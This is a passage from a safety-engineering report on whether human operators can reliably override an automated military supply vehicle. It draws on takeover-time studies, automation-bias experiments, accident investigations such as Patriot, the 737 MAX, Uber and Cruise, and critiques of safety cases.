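Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of drivers responded within a given time, but their data allow a rough estimate. In the 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median, because a few slow people pull the mean up. Suppose that the logarithms of response times follow a bell curve, which is a common approximation. The ratio then fixes the spread, σ, at √(2 ln 1.123), or about 0.48. If m is the median, the share of people who respond within t seconds is

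Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For urgent situations, m is 2.25/1.123, or 2.00 s, which gives Φ(1.04), or 85%, for a limit of 3.3 s.

In studies that tested drivers both with and without a warning, those without one took 0.58 s longer on average. The supply vehicle's operator gets no warning, so the table also shows estimates with 0.58 s added.

| Condition | Mean time | Share who respond within 3.3 s | Time within which 99% respond |
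|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent situation | 2.25 s | 85% | 6.1 s |
| Urgent situation, no warning | 2.83 s | 71% | 7.7 s |
| Holding a device | 3.61 s | 52% | 9.9 s |
| Holding a device, no warning | 4.19 s | 40% | 11.4 s |

Even the best of these shares leaves 15 of every 100 people unprotected. If the network misses one person in 1,000, that results in 15 failures in 100,000, compared with the one that the safety case allows. If the person walks towards the vehicle, the operator has just under 2.4 s, and the best share falls to about 65%.

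The developer could slow the vehicle down. For 99% of operators to have enough time, it could go no faster than about 5.3 m/s in the most favourable row and 3.2 m/s, a jogging pace, in the least favourable.

These estimates are rough, and the times for 99% depend heavily on the assumed curve. Reviews also differ on the effect of urgency. The *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked urgent requests to 36.7% longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found shorter times. The two reviews may have defined urgency differently.

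The estimates are more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment and that individual times could have been much longer than the means. They also note that drivers who crashed are outliers in the distribution. Someone who never notices the mechanic has no response time, so a curve fitted to response times leaves out the worst failures.

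There is some evidence of faster responses outside the laboratory. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose drivers took between 0.83 s and 3.10 s on average. But those drivers, unlike a remote operator, could feel the car move and see the road directly. Newcastle University (2024) reports that remote drivers who had disengaged from the task took 4.2 s longer to make critical strategic decisions. Deciding to stop is simpler than most strategic decisions, but even a delay half as long would use up most of the supply vehicle's 3.3 s.

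### After the driver has taken over

Drivers can still be in danger after taking over quickly. They can need up to 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car, according to research cited in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024).

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. The time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

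This shows that timing should not end at the moment of takeover. It doesn't show that taking over made things worse, since a gap that is already closing will usually keep closing until the brakes take effect. The supply vehicle's halt command has an advantage because it applies the full 4 m/s² of braking however hesitantly the operator presses the button. A developer who replaced the button with remote steering and pedals would lose this advantage and need evidence about how well operators drive in the first minute after taking over.

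### Long watches and rare events

Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness and the duration of automated driving out of their analysis because many studies didn't record them. Their figures therefore can't show how an operator performs in the third hour of a shift.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long watches to study why radar operators missed submarines. Royal Air Force personnel watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance then roughly levelled off. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they kept up their initial performance.

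People also tend to stop looking sooner, and to miss more, when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

The supply vehicle's operator has to find something much rarer. If the vehicle meets 50 people a day and the network misses one in 1,000, the operator has to spot a missed person about once every 20 days. If three operators share the work, each sees such a case about once every two months. A person standing in a road is easier to spot than a hammer in a suitcase, so the 30% figure doesn't transfer directly, but trials with frequent dummies wouldn't show how well operators spot people the network misses this rarely.

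### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

The largest experiment in a military setting tested whether people change their answer when a machine gives a different one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

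The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because much of the advice was correct. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does.

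In a follow-up that measured mistakes more directly, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong about an image that participants could check for themselves, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

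Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap. Timing could also explain it, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a developer who tells operators that the network is thoroughly tested may therefore make them slower to overrule it.

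The 95% confidence interval for the cadets runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. Even the lower end is more than four times the operator failure rate allowed in the supply vehicle's assurance case. The true rate may be higher, because the calculation seems to include people whose first answer was wrong. They already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch, so they would count as having resisted its advice.

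Another result has a similar problem. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have rejected about nine correct suggestions in ten. The figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

Neither experiment could test errors of omission, which are the supply vehicle's main problem. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested them with students in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some students had an automated aid that gave no alert for certain events, although accurate instruments showed them. These students responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. They could have done just as well as the others by reading the instruments.

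Wrong advice was also common in the aircraft experiments, which may have kept people suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The supply vehicle's network is right about 999 people in every 1,000, so its operator has good reason to trust it.

The results are harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. Participants judged each aircraft separately and chose between two answers, whereas someone supervising an agent may have to follow hundreds of connected steps, nearly all of them correct, and notice the one that is wrong. A developer who relies on a person to approve or halt such an agent needs to test how well people do that task.

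### Several vehicles at once

Armies would like one person to supervise many machines. Boardman and McNeish of Dstl warn in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that this may be infeasible when there are too many systems or when the systems require very fast responses. They suggest that setting limits beforehand may then be the only practical form of control.

Coventry University describes an experiment with an arrangement similar to the supply vehicle's, in which operators remotely monitored a small fleet of automated vehicles but did not drive them. Their performance held steady with five to seven vehicles and dropped considerably with nine. With three, some operators intervened too often, perhaps because they had too little to do.

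The operators' steady performance does not show that one person can safely supervise seven supply vehicles, because their responses were far too slow. They took 13 s on average to respond, and a supply vehicle travels 104 m in that time. An operator who took 13 s could stop the vehicle within 40 m only if it were moving at about 2.8 m/s or less. Part of the 13 s was spent assessing the situation, so an operator with a single stop button and a simple rule for using it might be quicker. The developer would have to show that the operator was at least four times quicker, and not just on average.

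Much research on controlling several vehicles assumes that the vehicles send requests for help. Colley and Rukzio (2025), for example, had 23 participants handle up to four requests at once, using three ways of guiding a vehicle. Such experiments can help designers build control rooms for vehicles that detect when they are stuck. The supply vehicle does not detect that it has missed someone, so it never sends a request.

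### Warnings, practice and forced checks

Warnings are the best-tested remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded 1.41 s faster to sounds and vibrations than to purely visual warnings, though only a handful of studies supported this result. The size of the benefit from warnings is uncertain: the review of 51 studies associated them with takeover times 64.7% shorter, while the 0.58 s difference found by Zhang and colleagues is a reduction closer to a fifth. The review of 51 studies also associated faster takeovers with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. Dangerous situations may cause both the faster takeovers and the crashes, but the association is still a reason not to judge a warning by response time alone.

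Warning operators about the mechanic would require a separate sensor, but the supply vehicle could use its map to sound a tone in the control room whenever a crossing or a row of parked trucks is ahead, whether or not anyone is there. In a few studies, drivers who could anticipate a takeover responded about 0.54 s faster. If the tone saved the full 0.54 s, the share of operators who respond in time without any other warning would rise from 71% to about 84%. However, operators might learn to ignore the tone, or relax whenever it was silent.

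Practice saves more time, at least within one experiment, but training people to expect machine errors has limits. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had engineering students use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, but even they didn't check everything they should have.

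Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple, or too hard to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To make people think about an AI's advice, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had some of the 199 participants in a 2021 experiment decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received advice with an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. The aircraft experiments also made people answer before they saw any advice, so an operator who sees the machine's answer first might do worse than the cadets.

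Forced checks suit decisions that can wait. If the vehicle stops at a junction, the software could make the operator mark everyone he sees before the "proceed" button works. Asking him to confirm an emergency stop would be a mistake, because the vehicle travels another 4 m with every extra half-second.

For long watches, the simplest remedy is Mackworth's half-hour rotation, which roughly doubles the number of operators the army has to pay. Another is used in airport security, where X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags. This makes threats less rare and shows supervisors who is missing them. The supply vehicle's control room could similarly insert artificial people into the video. They would have to resemble the people the network fails to detect. The army would also have to keep inserting them for as long as the vehicles run, because evidence from operators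 who see a target every shift doesn't apply to operators who see one every two months.

### Errors that no monitor was designed for

Supporters of human oversight can fairly reply that these experiments test people on problems the researchers chose. An operator can also react to something nobody planned for, such as smoke coming from the cargo, whereas a laser monitor that brakes for tall obstacles will not stop the vehicle for a fire in its load.

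People do intervene without being asked. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers began to act before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering. They also modelled how drivers brake, based on how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead relative to the remaining distance. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing faster than the model predicted for a human driver. Drivers apparently notice when a car isn't slowing as they would, which supports the earlier instruction to press stop whenever the vehicle isn't visibly slowing for someone.

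*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports how often safety drivers overrode trainees who were driving cars remotely in Las Vegas. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers, who sat in the cars, intervened in 183 relevant cases, or about once every 78 km. This is good evidence that an attentive person in the vehicle catches many mistakes. But a safety driver would expect human trainees to make errors, and these errors occurred about once every few hours of driving, often enough to keep someone alert.

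Both counts also leave out the cases where nobody intervened. Wang and Zhou's data include only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who failed to notice a hazard. An assurance case needs the number of errors caught and the number missed, but nobody knows how many surprises operators miss. The developer can therefore describe the operator's ability to catch surprises as a benefit, and should keep the operator for that reason, but can't use it to reach 99 in 100.

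### Simulators, cadets and combat

Simulators are a reasonable way to measure how fast people react. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between simple and realistic simulators, although only five of the 129 studies they reviewed used a real car. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) tested remote operation with delayed video in a simulator. Participants performed well enough, but the paper concluded that the field still needs studies of remote operation in real use.

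The cadets are closer to the people who would operate military systems, but they answered a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and misidentifying an aircraft would not have killed anyone. Combat could make people more careful or leave them with less attention for the screen. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an invented drone operator who loses her video to jamming while enemy drones hunt for her. She is using the drone's autonomous mode in the field for only the third time. The story contains no data, but it includes conditions that a developer could add to trials, such as poor video, unfamiliar equipment and a second urgent task.

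An afternoon's experiment cannot show how an operator behaves after 200 quiet shifts, so the army would have to collect that evidence in service, perhaps with the inserted figures.

Testing the same few people for longer wouldn't be enough. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between operators, as in the earlier example, ten operators can never provide more than the equivalent of 100 independent trials, however many shifts they work. The claim needs 299. Forty operators with 27 trials each would provide about 300, which would be enough if no operator missed a figure in any of the 1,080 trials.

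## Accident investigations and service records: overrides in deployed systems

Armed forces, airlines and car companies have relied on human overrides for decades. After a serious failure, investigators reconstruct what the operator saw and did, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Their reports cover conditions that are hard to reproduce in a trial, such as a missile crew in the first days of a war or a bored safety driver watching television.

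Two of the best-documented cases, the Patriot air defence system and the Boeing 737 MAX, involved no learned components, and engineers had written the rules that went wrong. The self-driving cars of Uber and Cruise almost certainly used learned components to recognise objects, as such cars generally do. The Patriot and 737 MAX cases are still useful to the developer of the supply vehicle, because most of the seven links in the override argument concern people, displays, radios and brakes.

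### Patriot: a minute to decide

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other programmed criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. Its transponder should have identified it as friendly but had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.

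The battery's crew launched the missile themselves, so their control was prior approval rather than a veto. They had about one minute to decide, about 18 times as long as the supply vehicle's operator has. They noticed the symbol on their screen in plenty of time, but the claim that the operator decides correctly failed.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through another battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. They also lacked one set of identification codes. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but hadn't focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

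US Central Command's investigators found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports their conclusion that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This should worry a developer more than a finding of negligence would, because the human check failed even though the crew did what the army had taught them.

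Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts two friendly aircraft among the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged in the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but operator training never covered this. In an assurance case, those test results would have been a defeater for the claim that crews could trust the system's classifications, and someone would have had to address it.

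The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one loss per 20,500 sorties, but 18% of the American engagements, because there were so few missiles. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the 18% figure, since it is much closer to the chance that the target on the screen is a friend.

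The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. However, a crew that waits to see whether a target changes course will sometimes delay engaging a real missile. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused any damage.

### The 737 MAX: a test without the alarms

Boeing relied on pilots to override MCAS, software it added to the 737 MAX. MCAS followed a simple threshold rule. If a single sensor reported that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings from around take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

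Pilots had two ways to intervene. Switches on the control wheel reversed the stabiliser's movement, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigator, explains that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Because of this mistaken assumption, Boeing classified the hazard as only "major", which weakened the safety requirements for the system.

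Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator, where its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and had pilots assess the result. But they didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that reading also triggered the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. This omission is an undercutting defeater, because pilots may well have coped with a moving stabiliser in the simulator, but the result didn't support the claim that they would recognise it among several other alarms.

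The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes without disconnecting the motor, and failed to counter the last few fully. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and appear from the flight data to have used them. By then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Their halt command had worked, but it left them with an aircraft they could hardly control. For the supply vehicle, this corresponds to the last of the seven links.

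A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He then turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. The crew flew by hand for the rest of the flight. This successful override is well documented, and the captain's brief test helps explain why it worked, because it confirmed which system was at fault. He was able to run this test because the aircraft was still under control.

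Pilots handled this failure on one of the three flights the NTSB examined. The flights weren't a random sample, because investigators looked closely at the successful one only after the same aircraft had crashed. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1% to about 91%, which is below the 99% that the supply vehicle needs.

The Flight Safety Foundation quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt describing a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and what these crews did when several alarms sounded at once. The most relevant of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA are that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that might accompany it, and that the FAA should develop robust methods for validating such assumptions. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to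 show pilots which action matters most when several alerts sound together.

The supply vehicle's developer can apply the first of these directly. If heavy radio use both degrades the video and sets off a weak-link alarm, the operator trials should include both the alarm and the degraded video.

### Uber: a driver who wasn't watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras.

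| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down, having just taken her eyes off the road |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looked down |
| 1.2 s | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second, with no alert | Looked up about 1 s before impact |
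| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Began to steer |

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency.

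Uber had made this driver its main protection in an emergency. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The one-second delay was meant to stop the car braking violently at false alarms, and Uber expected the driver to use that second to take over. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber also expected drivers to intervene only if a collision was imminent, which gave even an attentive driver a reason to wait.

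The software's errors in recognising the pedestrian probably came from learned components, but two rules that engineers had written made them much worse. One discarded the pedestrian's previous positions each time her classification changed, so the software couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. The other was the delay, and retraining a network wouldn't have removed either rule.

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, and the local police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². It therefore needed roughly 22 m to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 s at that speed. If the pedestrian was visible to a person as soon as the radar detected her, the driver had about 4.5 s to respond and still stop in time. By the rough curve used earlier for drivers without a warning, nearly nine in ten would respond within that time. This fits the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver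 would likely have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. That likelihood is enough to explain an accident, but not to support a safety case that needs 99 successes in 100.

Uber also had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely checked the recordings, so it may have missed evidence against its central assumption. The army could avoid this mistake by regularly checking recordings of its operators at work and treating what it finds as evidence for or against the claim that operators notice people.

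### Cruise and Waymo: moving again, and not moving

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car then classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

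IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car's software correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found after the collision: the software didn't detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

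No driver was in the car to hold the brake. The car stopped successfully, but the claim that it would remain in a safe state failed. Pulling over was far more dangerous here than staying still, although it is a sensible response to a minor collision in traffic. A remote operator would have had very little time to prevent it, because even at walking pace a car covers 6 m in little more than four seconds.

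Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A safer rule for the supply vehicle would be to stay where it is after any contact until someone has looked underneath. The assurance case would then need evidence that this person arrives quickly, since the vehicle may be blocking a road or resting on someone.

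The accident also shows how a developer's reports can mislead a regulator. California said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Cruise then commissioned the Exponent analysis and a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman (2024) notes in his own study of the crash that the public version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the technical findings, though this doesn't make them wrong.

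Driverless cars can also cause trouble by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars, which use learned components extensively, normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for a response, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

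Each of those cars behaved reasonably on its own, but the weak assumption was that remote workers would have time for all of them. If ten workers each need 30 s to answer a request, they can answer 20 a minute. When 200 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes, and during a blackout it may be blocking a fire engine. A safety case that relies on prior approval therefore has to account for the whole fleet stopping at once.

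### Auto GCAS: counting crashes that didn't happen

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, described earlier, has one of the best service records of any runtime assurance system. It contains no learned components and relies on a stored map of the terrain. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later totals are higher.

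In the best-known incident, in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. In the cockpit video that the Air Force released, his instructor, flying nearby, tells him to recover. The instructor had noticed the danger and knew the right response, but he could not control the student's aircraft. The automatic system pulled it out of its dive.

Calling an activation a "save" means concluding from the recorded flight path that the aircraft would have hit the ground and that the pilot wouldn't have pulled up in time. The designers made the system wait until almost the last moment so that it wouldn't annoy pilots, who can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. This delay makes the judgement easier, because a pilot who was aware of the ground would nearly always have pulled up by then. An activation during ordinary flying is therefore fairly good evidence that the pilot was unconscious,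 disoriented or looking elsewhere, although a few of these pilots might still have reacted in the last second and a half.

To calculate a success rate from the number of saves, the Air Force would also have to count the crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't, including any in which the pilot had switched it off. The record is good evidence that a late automatic recovery can save people who would otherwise do nothing. It offers much less support for the supply vehicle's monitor, which has to avoid people who move, such as mechanics, rather than mapped terrain.

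### A false alarm in 1983

People have also overruled machines when obeying them could have been disastrous. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warning from the satellites, which had no learned components.

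Petrov later said he made his decision because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust a system that was still new. The Patriot crew also had time to think, but they had no second source of information that contradicted the computer, and the army had trained them to trust it.

Petrov's decision does not show that people in posts like his generally decide correctly. The same reasoning would look like a fatal error if the missiles had been real. Most of the details come from his own recollections, and the public learned about the incident only in the 1990s.

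### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. It may have chosen its own target after its operators' last input. Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined wreckage told the New York Times that operators had directed the drone to the station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks then selected the target. The drone failed to get around a neighbouring building and never reached the tanks. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises the investigation.

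The deaths are well established. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of hardware from Russian drones show one of its small computers, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. The claim that the drone selected its own target is a Ukrainian assessment, and Outlook India notes that Russia hasn't publicly confirmed it. Investigators found no remote-control antennas on other drones of this kind. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that missing antennas wouldn't prove autonomous targeting, because a drone could follow a programmed route. The stronger evidence is a recovered computer's code, which the Ukrainian experts say lists the kinds of object to attack.

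If the assessment is right and this drone had no antennas either, it had no override, so an operator who saw people at the petrol station after launch couldn't have called it back.

### What the records leave out

Investigators choose their cases by outcome. Suppose the operators of a fleet of supply vehicles try to stop a vehicle 1,000 times and fail ten times. The accident files would contain only the ten failures, and they would look the same if the operators had failed ten times in 20 attempts. Accident reports can therefore show that a particular step in an override can fail, and often how, but not how often it works.

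Successful overrides leave few records. After landing, the Lion Air captain who had used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light, but apparently did not mention using the switches. The next crew took off with the fault still present. A fuller report might have given them the diagnosis he had made in flight.

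Where organisations do record interventions, they usually miss the hazards that nobody noticed, as in the driving studies described earlier. Some recorded interventions may also have been unnecessary, because the vehicle would have braked by itself a moment later. An early override is usually safer than a late one, but its necessity is harder to prove.

Military records are even harder to use. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and classified the rest, and Hawley draws on inquiry reports that are also classified. Even with access to those reports, the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish the exact causes. Armies have good reasons to hide how their air defences fail, but developers who want to learn from those failures may never see the evidence.

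The developer of the supply vehicle can avoid some of these problems by deciding beforehand what to record. The army could keep all the video and mount a few fixed cameras beside the road, so that reviewers can find people whom both the network and the operator missed. The reviewers would count every miss by the network, whatever the outcome. At 50 people a day, one vehicle would produce about 18 misses a year. If the operators stopped the vehicle in time on all 18 occasions, the record would support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that they succeed at least about 85% of the time. A fleet of 17 vehicles could collect the 299 cases needed to support the original claim in about a year, provided that the cases were independent, nobody retrained the network in the meantime and the operators never failed.

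## Studies of assurance cases: whether the method finds the faults

The developer of the supply vehicle could collect all the evidence described so far, from brake tests to operator trials, without writing an assurance case. Writing one takes months, so it ought to reveal faults that the engineers would otherwise miss, such as the display that left the mechanic off the operator's plan. Researchers have published much advice on writing assurance cases but few measurements of whether they work, and the best-known evidence comes from a case that failed.

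### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the accident would not have happened if the people who wrote the case had used proper skill and care.

*The Nimrod Review*, a page of extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, names the organisations that prepared the Nimrod safety case as the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Work on the case started in 2001, when Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years. The case included a log of hazards, and the engineers had to assess the risk of each one and show what kept it acceptable. They missed the most important danger. A duct carrying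 very hot air from the engines ran close to parts of the fuel system, and fuel that escaped, probably during air-to-air refuelling, could reach the duct and ignite.

BAE Systems presented its work as complete in 2004, when about 40% of the hazards were still open and roughly another 30% were unclassified. The company didn't tell the ministry how much remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, which turned the case into a "paperwork" exercise. Hawkins quotes his reminder that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

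The supply vehicle's case could fail in the same way. Someone could enter "operator doesn't notice person" in the hazard log, add "further training recommended" and move on to the next hazard. This would make the log look more thorough without making the vehicle safer. Putting the number of open hazards and defeaters on the first page of the safety case report would help.

The safety case failed to reveal the danger, and it may have taken up time that engineers could have spent inspecting aircraft. Some critics go further and blame the method itself. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Haddon-Cave's report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That seems too strong, because the duct was there long before anyone wrote the case.

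Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). But the ministry rejected his proposal to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

### Confirmation bias

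Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She objects, in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence as support. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. Regulators may pick up the same bias from reading the developer's argument first. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

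Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld, questioned whether the bias Leveson criticised is specific to safety cases. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), he asked why it wouldn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf just as badly, since many of them work for the manufacturers. Later events suggest that it can affect them. Boeing certified the 737 MAX mainly by complying with detailed rules, yet when its engineers tested their assumption about pilots, they left out the alarms that would have cast doubt on it. Leveson's criticism therefore seems to apply wherever the people who build a system also judge it. Safety cases are still open to that criticism, but dropping them wouldn't remove the bias.

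Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development. That may be false in general, but work on the Nimrod safety case started decades after the aircraft's development ended.

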